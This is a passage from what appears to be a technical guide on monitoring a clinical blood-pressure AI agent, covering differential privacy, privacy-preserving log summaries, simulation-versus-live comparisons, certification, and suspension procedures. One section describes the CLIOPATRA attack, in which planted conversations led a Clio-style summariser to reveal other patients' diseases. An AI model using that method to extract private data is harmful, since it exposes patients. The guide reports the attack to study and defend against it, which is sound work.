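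With secure aggregation, the twenty clinics can learn that they had 60 severe events in total without any clinic revealing its own count of three. But the total would also be 60 if one clinic had 41 events and the others had one each, so it doesn't show whether one clinic is doing much worse than the rest, which is what the team most needs to know. Mistakes are also hard to find. If a clinic types 30 instead of 3, the total rises to 87 and nobody can tell from it which entry is wrong.

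The clinics can reduce this problem by also adding up the squares of their counts. This sum is 180 when every clinic has three events and 1,700 when one clinic has 41. The coordinator still can't tell which clinic is responsible, but knows to ask all twenty to check their own figures.

Secure aggregation protects the inputs but not the result. A total of one describes a single patient, and anyone who has this month's total both with and without a particular clinic can subtract to find that clinic's count.

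### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the result by adding random noise, so that one person's data barely changes what the clinics publish. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a paper on a Google system for summarising chatbot conversations, use the standard definition:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

Here *M* is the procedure that produces the published figures, *x* and *x*′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and *E* is any set of possible results. *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. *δ* (delta) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit, and it is zero in the method below.

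For example, a clinic might have 24 overrides in 300 recommendations. The total number of recommendations is public and each patient has one, so the only private information is whether a clinician overrode it. Changing one patient's entry changes the override count by one. To achieve differential privacy with *ε* = 0.5, the clinic adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/*ε* = 2. The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 overrides.

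With *ε* = 0.5, changing one patient's entry can make any given result at most 1.65 times as likely. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that a clinician overrode a particular patient's recommendation, the published figure can raise that to about 15% at most, even if the neighbour already knows the other 299 patients' entries.

The published count will be between 18 and 30 about 95% of the time. On 300 recommendations, a standard deviation of 2.8 overrides is 0.9 percentage points. Sampling error, the chance variation in which patients come to the clinic and what clinicians decide, is 1.6 points. The two combine to 1.8 points, so the noise added for privacy reduces precision relatively little. If the team uses the noisy counts in a monthly control chart with limits at three standard deviations, its chance of detecting a rise in the override rate from 8% to 12% falls from about a third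 to about a quarter. The clinic's own staff avoid this loss because they can still run their charts on the exact log.

The same noise makes a monthly count of serious harms too unreliable for deciding safely whether to stop the agent. If there were no serious harms, the published count would still be 2 or more in 18% of months, and if there were two, it would be zero or less equally often.

Pooling makes the noise matter much less. If each of the twenty clinics adds its own noise, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 13 overrides, or 0.2 percentage points on 6,000 recommendations. If the clinics use secure aggregation and add noise only once, to the total, the standard deviation stays at 2.8 overrides, or less than 0.05 percentage points.

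#### Repeated releases

Each new figure about the same patient weakens that patient's privacy guarantee. Under *basic composition*, the epsilons add up, so twelve monthly releases at 0.5 have a total *ε* of 6. For a patient who appears in all twelve, the limit on the ratio rises from 1.65 to about 400. In the worst case, the neighbour's suspicion could then go from 10% to 98%. More sophisticated accounting often gives a lower total, but a clinic can't promise a patient *ε* = 0.5 for the year if it uses that much every month. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, it would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 34 overrides to a monthly count of 24.

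Privacy losses don't add up in this way when the figures cover different patients. If the clinic publishes separate override counts for patients under 80 and those 80 or over, each patient affects only one count, so the total privacy loss is still 0.5. If it publishes an override count and a hospital admission count for the same patients, the total is 1. The clinic should therefore publish a few useful figures instead of everything it can calculate. It should also publish each figure only once, because anyone who saw many noisy versions of the same count could average the noise away.

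#### Patients with several decisions

The calculation so far was based on one recommendation per patient. If a patient can have three in a month, that patient can change the override count by three, and the clinic must add three times as much noise for the same protection. The noise then has a standard deviation of 8.5 overrides, or 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the sampling error.

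Liu and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, and they leave protecting people with several conversations to future work. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that one such person can affect several stages of the analysis and several published statistics. A privacy guarantee for each person therefore requires a limit on how much that person contributes.

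The clinics could count only one recommendation per patient per month, but this would discard the most data from patients whose doses change often, who are probably the hardest to treat correctly. A limit of two or three may be a better compromise for the pooled figures, which would still be usable with more noise.

### Separate channels for trends and incidents

The next table shows what a coordinator would see if each of the twenty clinics had three severe events. The noisy figures assume *ε* = 0.5 and at most one event per patient.

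| Method | What the coordinator sees | What the coordinator can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression below 11 | "Under 11", twenty times | Whether the total is 0 or 200 |
| Federated counts | 3, twenty times | The individual cases |
| Secure aggregation | 60 | Whether one clinic had most of them |
| Noise added by each clinic | Twenty figures, mostly between −3 and 9, with a total usually between 35 and 85 | Which clinics had any events |
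| Secure aggregation, with noise added once | A total usually between 54 and 66 | Which clinics had any events |

Adding noise to the pooled total therefore preserves the warning that suppression removes, because a rise from the usual 20 events to 60 would still be obvious. But these figures don't show what happened to the patients, and one death from a wrong dose may be reason enough to act.

The clinics therefore need two channels. They can widely share pooled rates with added noise to track trends in overrides, escalations and common outcomes. For each severe event, the clinic should send the full coded log entry, without noise, to a small safety team that keeps it confidential. That team might read 60 entries and find that 45 came from prompt 14, a pattern the pooled rates would not show. The entries are still patient data, even though they are pseudonymised, so only a few people should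 have access to them.

The pooled total also helps check whether clinics are reporting severe events through the confidential channel. If the total suggests about 60 severe events but the safety team has received only 35 reports, some clinics are failing to report.

### Summaries of conversation logs

Counts can reveal only problems that someone has thought to count, so new kinds of failure are more likely to appear first in free text, such as clinicians' comments or their conversations with an agent. Several AI companies use language models to summarise many conversations so that analysts can look for patterns without reading the conversations themselves.

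*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details, and another model removes any description that still contains them.

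Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. But they offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because one is hard to give for detailed written descriptions.

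#### Tests of the privacy layers

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, identifiers leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and masking anything that looked like an identifier cut the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This was an easy test for the masking, because the software had patterns for the planted text. The masking would not have caught the bakery or the recent death mentioned in Dr Hale's comment.

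In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a tougher case, in which an attacker adds conversations designed to make the system reveal someone else's. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. With the most vulnerable set of language models, the attacker could identify the disease in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Anthropic's own models, for which Clio's instructions were written, the figure was 17%. In a related test, the automated privacy check flagged none of 163 summaries that had revealed a disease.

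The attack worked less often in larger collections. With Anthropic's models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed 26% of diseases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The twenty clinics have 6,000 recommendations a month, which puts them closer to the smaller, more vulnerable collections. But an attacker would have to get text into a clinic's records, which is harder than opening a chatbot account. Patients who can message the clinic might be able to do this.

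Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from published summaries, and the team could not identify any. This is useful evidence about those summaries, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their attack. The audit considered only an outsider working from what Anthropic publishes.

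#### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, applies differential privacy to the whole process. It adds noise when it forms the clusters and when it counts their members. For each sampled conversation, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes each summary from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

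Privacy protection makes the summaries less detailed. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a system without privacy protection. At the strictest setting they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total *ε* of at least 4, eight times the value in the clinic example. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared. Unusual topics seem the most likely to be lost, so the summaries could miss a new kind of agent failure when it first appears.

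Noise distorts results much less when there is more data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study how people create images with Google's Gemini. It analysed 2.1 million conversations with a total *ε* of at most 0.04 and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The twenty clinics would need 29 years to collect 2.1 million recommendations. If a clinic used an *ε* of 0.04 for a single count, the noise would have a standard deviation of 35, more than the 24 overrides the clinic expects in a month.

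#### Reading the clusters

Summaries that protect privacy can still be misleading. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each through its system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions led to miscategorized conversations, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

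Anthropic also warns against using cluster size to measure how often a harm occurs. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. A cluster called "ignored kidney results" could therefore grow from 40 cases to 70 even if the agent hasn't changed, so the team shouldn't use cluster sizes to detect drift. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to find out what each category contains.

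Unlike the outside researchers, clinic staff can read the original entries. Each clinic could run the summarising software on its own network and check 20 entries from any worrying cluster against the log. If the problem is real, the clinics can give it a code, count it at every site and pool the counts with secure aggregation. A clinic without suitable computers could send its text to protected hardware elsewhere. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model processes the text inside such hardware and only differentially private totals come out. The clinic would then need to keep its own copy of the text so that staff could check the 20 entries.

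## Comparing live results with simulation predictions

A control chart compares this month's override rate with the rates from earlier months, so it can't reveal a problem that has existed since launch. To find such a problem, the monitoring team needs a prediction made before launch. For the blood-pressure agent, that is the 8% override rate predicted in simulation. If clinicians override 12% of recommendations, either the agent is doing worse than expected or the prediction was wrong. To tell which, the team has to know how the developers made the prediction.

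### Simulated patients, past records and simulated clinicians

| Source of prediction | How it works | What it can predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | A language model plays a patient from a written case | Whether the agent asks the right questions, notices danger signs and escalates, even in rare cases | How often such cases occur, and how real patients forget, misunderstand or hold things back |
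| Replay of past records | The agent works through old cases using data from the chart | How the agent copes with the clinics' past case mix and missing data | Results of tests that nobody ordered, and how patients would have fared on the agent's advice |
| Simulated clinicians | Software accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation according to set rules | The override rate, if clinicians behave as the rules assume | How clinicians really behave |

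Many test systems mix simulation with replay of real records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) contrasts AgentClinic, which simulates a whole consultation, with ClinEnv, which divides real hospital admissions into a series of decisions. A replay of real records may still need some simulation. If the agent requests a potassium test that nobody ordered at the time, the developer has to return "not available" as the result or use a model to generate one.

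### Hindsight in replayed records

Doctors write a discharge summary after they know the diagnosis, so a test case based on that summary can reveal the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao measured how much this matters in a November 2026 audit, *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using 27,489 emergency admissions to one US hospital. They looked for hindsight in the case descriptions that agents read and in simulated test results, because the model that generates those results often has access to the diagnosis.

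The case descriptions had by far the larger effect. Four language models choosing among 50 groups of diagnoses were right 25.4% of the time when given the hospital's arrival records and the patient's earlier medical history. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with summaries like those in existing benchmarks, and to 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not narrow the gap. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding), gave similar clues.

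This gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The records had no doctor's notes from the time of arrival, and a doctor would have learned some of the extra details by asking the patient.

In four tests, Zhu and colleagues found no sign that simulated laboratory results leaked the diagnosis, although benchmark developers have worried more about these results. Telling the simulator the diagnosis let a separate model recover it from the results at most 1.4 percentage points more often.

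A fifth test, of whether a leak would raise an agent's score, was inconclusive. The agent got 20.7% of diagnoses right with real laboratory results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none, so it was hardly using the results. In an unplanned analysis of 175 cases where laboratory results matter more, however, a stronger agent scored higher when the simulator knew the patient's history and diagnosis.

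A sixth test, of the case descriptions, found no effect because Zhu and colleagues had chosen a poor measure. They compared the probabilities that two classifiers assigned to the correct diagnosis, but these probabilities were on different scales. The classifiers' accuracy did differ, by 13.4 points, but the researchers still counted the test as failed. They later registered another test of the case descriptions on different patients, which confirmed the effect.

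Simulated results from general-purpose language models preserved only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real results, depending on the measure, compared with 70% to 84% for models trained on hospital records. One simulator that was given the patient's history and diagnosis replaced 61% of unexpectedly normal results with the abnormal result typical of the disease. A simulator like this would give the blood-pressure agent too many kidney patients with high potassium and too few with normal potassium.

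The twenty clinics can avoid much of the hindsight by reconstructing each chart as it stood when the clinician decided. If a note from April records that lisinopril raised a patient's potassium, the agent should not have that note when it proposes a dose for March.

### SimClinician

Predicting the override rate also requires a model of the clinicians. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists who review an AI's estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress. The cases came from 276 recorded interviews. A simulated psychologist could accept an estimate, move it up or down, or defer the decision. The researchers ran 10,000 cases under each of 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and attitude to the AI.

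The researchers' main result, that asking psychologists to confirm an override raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points, follows from a rule in the simulation software. The program gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random. If it picks an override whose probability is below a set threshold, it changes the override to an acceptance. Confirmation can therefore only raise acceptance, and the size of the rise depends on the threshold the researchers chose. The simulation illustrates what would happen if psychologists abandoned doubtful overrides when asked to confirm them, but it is not evidence that they do.

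The assumed attitude to the AI had an even larger effect. Simulated psychologists who preferred to err on the side of safety accepted about 94% of the estimates, while those reluctant to escalate accepted about 39%. Simulating more cases would not show which figure is more realistic, because it reduces only chance variation within the simulation.

The simulation also can't predict how long a psychologist's review will take. In 95% of cases, a simulated decision took less than 0.14 seconds. This figure measures the software's speed, and a psychologist would need far longer, so it doesn't support Cenacchi and colleagues' conclusion that confirmation barely slows the work.

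### Shadow mode as the next step

In shadow mode, an agent works with current patients instead of simulated patients or old records, but its output has no effect on care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) partly used this approach to test AMIE, Google's conversational agent for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses. AMIE questioned 100 patients before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. The patients and their clinicians saw its suggested diagnoses, but its management plans went only into the log.

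Physicians later compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' own without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers could therefore identify these weaknesses before any clinician used the plans.

A month in shadow mode would show the blood-pressure team the current case mix and the share of patients with missing potassium results. It would produce no overrides, but clinicians who weren't treating the patients could review 500 of the silent recommendations. If they would have rejected or materially changed 55, the estimated override rate would be 11%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 14%. The live rate could still differ, because the reviewers wouldn't have a patient waiting.

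### Making a prediction testable

If the team predicts only that clinicians will accept most of the agent's recommendations, almost any result will fit. A more useful prediction for the blood-pressure agent would be:

> In the first full month, clinicians will reject or materially change 8% of the recommendations they review (95% interval: 7.3% to 8.7%). This assumes that 20% of the recommendations are for complex patients, with an override rate of 20%, and 80% are for simple patients, with a rate of 5%. It applies to the model of 3 March with prompt 14.

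This prediction uses the same metric and denominator as the live log. An agreement rate from before launch, such as the one for Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, can be compared with a live rate only if both cover the same kinds of case and count edits the same way. The clinics also need a definition of "complex" that software can apply, such as a patient who has kidney disease or takes at least five regular medicines.

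The interval allows for chance variation among 6,000 live recommendations and, in this example, 100,000 simulated ones, but not for mistaken assumptions in the simulator. The team could run the simulation with several plausible sets of assumptions, such as stricter and more lenient clinicians, and report the full range of results.

Registering the prediction before launch prevents the team from adjusting it after seeing the result. Before each run, Zhu and colleagues recorded their hypothesis, main measure, decision rule and what they would do if the test failed. This was a weaker safeguard than fixing a single plan in advance, because they designed each test after learning the previous result. But it stopped them from replacing the poor measure in their sixth test with one that showed an effect. The clinics could deposit their prediction with an outside body and keep any revisions beside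 the original.

### From a predicted 8% to an observed 12%

Suppose that 40% of the live recommendations are for complex patients, twice the share that the simulation assumed. The team can correct the prediction by applying the simulated override rates to the live case mix:

| | Simulated override rate | Recommendations assumed | Overrides predicted | Live recommendations | Corrected prediction |
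|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex patients | 20% | 1,200 | 240 | 2,400 | 480 |
| Simple patients | 5% | 4,800 | 240 | 3,600 | 180 |
| All patients | | 6,000 | 480 (8%) | 6,000 | 660 (11%) |

In live use, clinicians override 720 of the 6,000 recommendations, or 12%. Case mix explains 180 of the 240 extra overrides, or three of the four percentage points. The standard error of an 11% rate in 6,000 recommendations is √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 6,000), or about 0.4 points, so the remaining point is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 75 months.

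That calculation treats the simulated rates as exact, which is reasonable with 100,000 simulated recommendations. With only 1,000, the corrected prediction would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the remaining gap could plausibly be due to chance.

The calculation also assumes that overrides are independent, but some clinicians are stricter than others. If 100 clinicians each review 60 recommendations, and the correlation between decisions by the same clinician is 0.02, the standard error rises to 0.6 points. The gap is then only 1.7 standard errors, which is worth investigating but could still be due to chance.

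Correcting for case mix can also hide a fault in the agent. For example, an agent that is meant to escalate most complex cases might stop doing so after a change to its prompt. The share of complex patients among the reviewed recommendations would then rise, and the correction would treat a change in the agent's behaviour as a change in the patients. The team should check whether the share of complex patients also rose among all cases sent to the agent, including those it escalated.

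### Explaining the remaining point

The other 60 overrides could be due to the agent, the clinicians, the interface or the simulator. The team can start by looking at each group of patients separately. If all 60 concern complex patients, the override rate for that group is 22.5% instead of 20%, a gap of about 3 standard errors. If they all concern simple patients, the rate is 6.7% instead of 5%, a gap of more than 4 standard errors.

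| Possible cause | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A new prompt makes it overlook old potassium results | Overrides rise after the update, blinded reviewers find more wrong recommendations, and the new version does worse on the same simulated cases |
| Clinicians | A new guideline makes them stricter | Overrides rise without an update, blinded reviewers find no more errors than before, and clinicians reject more of the correct test cases |
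| Interface | A redesigned screen hides patients' home readings | Overrides rise only at clinics with the new screen, and review times change there |
| Simulator | All the simulated patients take their tablets | The gap exists from the first day at every clinic, and many overrides have a reason that the simulation didn't include |

To use this evidence, the team needs to log the version of the screen as well as the version of the agent. It also needs the blinded reviews and known test cases described earlier to separate the agent's errors from clinicians' responses in the override formula.

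The override rate may rise for more than one reason. If the clinics introduce a new screen and a new prompt on the same day, the team can't tell from the log which of them raised the rate. Introducing the screen at ten clinics a month before the others would let the team compare override rates with and without it.

### Revising the simulator

If the extra overrides all concern complex patients, began on the first day and mostly have the code "patient not taking the medicine", the simulator was probably wrong to assume that patients take their medicine. The agent's recommendations in those cases still count as errors.

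The team should first change the simulator's share of complex patients from 20% to 40%. It can then combine the simulated override rate for these patients with the live one. If the team gives the simulated rate of 20% the same weight as 600 real recommendations, it adds 120 overrides in 600 to the live 540 in 2,400, which gives 660 in 3,000, or 22%. The next month's prediction is then 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11.8%. This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, in which live data count for more as they accumulate.

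Even if the override rate improves, the simulated patients still need to behave realistically. The simulation should now include some who miss their tablets and some who are vague about missing them. *KlinikeBench* (2026) describes software for making such revisions. Clinicians read a conversation between the agent and a simulated patient, mark replies as correct, partly correct or wrong, rewrite the patient's instructions and run the conversation again.

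Simulated clinicians also need to be checked against real ones. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend a pilot with a few real clinicians, after which the developers adjust the simulated ones to match and rerun the simulation before wider use. They also suggest using hospitals' existing override logs to set the starting override rates.

The team then has to test the revised simulator on new data, because a simulator fitted to March's overrides will match them even if its assumptions are wrong. The team could check whether it predicts April's overrides, or fit it to data from ten clinics and check its predictions for the other ten.

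The team should find the cause of a discrepancy before changing any rates in the simulator, because revising it too soon can hide a fault. If a bad prompt caused the extra 60 overrides, a simulator adjusted to match them would predict a 12% override rate the following month, and the agent's poor performance would look normal.

### Certifying outputs that skip review

Developers can also use past cases to decide which of an agent's outputs clinicians no longer need to check. In November 2026, Qiu, Sun and colleagues tested a way of doing this in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Their agent is a small language model that runs on a hospital's own computers. After the model reaches a diagnosis, it rates whether the patient's history and test results are sufficient to support one. It does this without access to the proposed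 diagnosis or the reasoning behind it. The hospital would accept the agent's diagnoses for roughly the half of cases with the highest ratings and send the rest to clinicians.

Before launch, the hospital tries the agent on 120 to 300 past cases and fixes the rating needed for acceptance. The agent passes if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the accepted diagnoses is at least 95%. Qiu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which has a lower limit of

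[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of accepted cases, *p* is the share of them that were correct and *z* is 1.645. With 150 accepted cases, three errors give a lower limit of 95.1%, which passes, and four give 94.2%, which fails. The agent therefore has to get 98% of these cases right to establish that its true accuracy is probably at least 95%.

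If an agent fails, the hospital has it repeat each consultation five times and uses the consensus diagnosis. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

On 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. To test the certification, the researchers randomly split each collection of cases 200 times, certifying the agent on one part and checking it on the other. Depending on the setting, the agent was falsely certified in 0% to 3.5% of the splits, passing on the first part but falling short of 95% on the second. On a harder set of cases from nine groups of specialties, the agent never passed, even with the target lowered to 90%.

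Accuracy also depended on case mix. Among 181 patients with liver cancer, 14% had the rarer of two types. The agent was right in 98.9% of the accepted cases, but all the patients in those cases had the more common type. When the researchers added patients until 37% had the rarer type, accuracy in the accepted cases fell to 88.3%. Repeating the consultation could not correct errors caused by missing information, because the agent tended to make the same mistake each time.

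Qiu and colleagues warn that certification before launch can't replace monitoring afterwards, and that one hospital can't simply use another's threshold. Their study registration, dated 12 November 2026, covers analyses they had already completed, so it doesn't protect against choosing favourable results. The emergency cases came from the hospital database that Zhu and colleagues audited, and records written with hindsight may have made some diagnoses easier.

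A target of 95% would be too low for the blood-pressure agent. If 3,000 recommendations a month took effect without review, a 5% error rate would mean 150 wrong recommendations a month.

### How well simulation predicts practice

Very few published studies have measured the same clinical agent both in simulation and with real patients. The research on AMIE comes closest, though its underlying model changed between studies. In earlier tests with actors as patients, AMIE outperformed primary care physicians at diagnosis and management. It no longer outperformed clinicians when Brodeur and colleagues tested it with real patients. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but blinded physicians found no significant difference in quality between its lists and the clinicians'.

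The change doesn't prove that the simulations exaggerated AMIE's ability. In the earlier studies, the physicians could communicate with the actors only by text. In the clinic, physicians could examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's own transcript. The researchers also switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 patients because its replies were too slow.

Physicians rated AMIE's live conversations more highly than its earlier simulated ones, but real patients tended to give lower ratings than the actors had, and consistently lower ones for trust. Fewer than half the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Patients may have trusted it less because, unlike the actors, they had private information at stake.

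The live study also exposed problems that a simulation would normally omit, such as clinicians not having time to read the case. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on the same ten medical scenarios with the same three language models. Most of the 1,298 real participants, recruited in the UK, discussed the scenarios with a model, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but real people using the models did so in less than 34.5%. Simulated users chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for real people using the models.

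The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. Simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. In 16 of the 30 real conversations that the researchers read, the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer.

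These participants were imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for patients using newer systems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found a gap outside medicine when it compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents appear more successful than they were with people. A simulated patient who readily admits to missing tablets would make the blood-pressure agent look better in the same way.

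### The case for and against relying on simulation

The best argument for simulation is that it can test how an agent handles rare dangers without putting patients at risk. A developer can run 1,000 simulated cases of a dangerous drug combination that the clinics would rarely see, and repeat them after every update.

Simulation also seems better at comparing versions of an agent than at predicting how often one will succeed. In the hindsight audit, all six agents scored higher with the benchmark-style descriptions, but their ranking barely changed. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports that Google's developers, while building a video version of AMIE, ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without particular parts of the system. But the same language model simulated the patients and graded the agent, so a weakness in that model could have affected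 both.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a better test, in which clinicians played the patients. Independent evaluators rated 18 clinical skills, and an agent trained on simulated patients outscored the original model on all of them. This is good evidence that training in simulation can carry over to conversations with people, though the test included no real patients.

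The main argument against relying on simulation is that its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier audit, PULSE-CARE, in which agents' scores changed substantially when the researchers swapped one patient simulator for another. SimClinician's acceptance rate also changed with the psychologists' assumed attitude. When researchers have compared simulated users with real ones, the simulated users have made the AI look better.

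A failure in simulation is more informative than a success. If the blood-pressure agent recommends a dangerous dose for a cooperative simulated patient with a complete chart, the developers should fix the agent before launch. If it handles 1,000 such patients without a dangerous error, its rate of dangerous errors is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence (by the rule of three), but only for patients who resemble the simulated ones. Clinics would still need to check the agent just as closely with real patients who forget their tablets or have missing test results.

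## Acting on an alarm and reporting it

While the monitoring team investigates an alarm, the agent usually keeps making recommendations. The twenty clinics together get about 200 a day, so if the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, each day of delay adds about ten extra wrong recommendations. The team therefore needs steps it can take before it knows the cause.

The table lists six possible steps for the blood-pressure agent, from least to most disruptive. All twenty clinics have appointed the same clinician as safety lead, and each clinic also has its own medical director.

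| Step | What happens | Who can order it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data | An analyst looks for failed data feeds, double-counted cases and changes in how clinics count overrides | The analyst on duty | An hour or two |
| Review cases | Clinicians judge 50 recent overrides and 50 approvals | The safety lead | About eight hours of clinicians' time |
| Restrict the scope | The agent escalates all cases of one kind, such as patients with kidney disease | The safety lead, or a medical director for one clinic | More work for clinicians |
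| Restore clinician approval | Changes that the agent was making alone wait for a clinician | The same people | Slower treatment |
| Return to an earlier version | Engineers reinstate the previous prompt, model or tools | The safety lead, with the vendor's help | Old faults may come back |
| Suspend the agent | Clinicians handle every case themselves | Any medical director for one clinic, the safety lead for all | Delays where clinicians are short of time |

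The team doesn't have to take the steps in order. If a patient dies after a wrong dose, the safety lead should suspend the agent for similar patients before investigating.

The blood-pressure agent already needs approval for every change, so the fourth step applies only if the clinics have since let it act alone in some cases. The clinics could still move it from level A2 down to A1, where clinicians write each order themselves. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an agent's actions when the conditions that supported them no longer hold.

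Engineers can restore an old prompt in minutes, but an old model only if the vendor still offers it. The data connector may also have changed since the old version was last used, so the team should first test that version on saved cases. After a suspension, someone has to withdraw the draft orders still waiting in clinicians' queues. The clinics also have to use the linkage key to find patients already taking a dose that the faulty version recommended.

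Tight restrictions on a tool can lead clinicians to work around them without oversight. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a hospital tool that lets clinicians write and share their own search tasks. When the hospital restricted who could write tasks, clinicians developed them in personal documents that nobody oversaw. Clinicians ran 752 shared tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two of the tasks completed the central review for use across the organisation. The study recommends letting anyone write tasks, logging all of them and reviewing the most widely used ones more strictly.

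### Limits fixed before launch

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what will trigger recalibration, suspension, revalidation or retirement, and naming a clinical and a technical owner. For the blood-pressure agent, the limits might be:

- If potassium results stop arriving for more than an hour, the agent escalates every case that needs one.
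- If the combined override chart reaches its alarm level, clinicians review 50 overrides and 50 approvals within one working day.
- If three or more of the 50 approvals were wrong, the safety lead restricts the agent or restores the earlier version.
- If the agent's advice probably contributed to a death or a life-threatening event, the agent stops for all similar patients that day.

The third limit is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. In the earlier override example, 1.1% of the better agent's approvals were wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain three or more errors about 2% of the time. For the worse agent, with 6.3% wrong, this would happen about 60% of the time. A sample with one or two errors should lead to a larger review, because it doesn't rule out a high error rate.

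The clinics should set these limits before launch because people are more likely to explain away an alarm once they depend on the agent. A team that sees an override rate of 12% can easily persuade itself that 13% is the right limit. The main objection is that nobody knows the right limits before the agent has treated anyone. The clinics can allow for this by letting the safety lead act before a limit is reached and requiring a written reason from anyone who wants to keep the agent running after a limit is passed. One person can suspend the agent, but restarting it should require a committee's approval.

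Someone also has to be responsible for each step. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned the duty to monitor or correct a clinical AI. Kallur reports that the American Medical Association's framework assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the vendor is responsible for telling the clinics about a model update, since only the vendor knows about it in advance. The clinics are responsible for deciding whether the agent stays on.

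### Hyperscribe at Canvas Medical

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), Canvas Medical, a US company that sells electronic health records, describes in detail how it corrects an agent in use. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into chart updates such as a diagnosis or a prescription. It transcribes the audio, lists the actions that the conversation calls for, fills in their details and converts them into commands for the health record. Canvas can log each stage separately.

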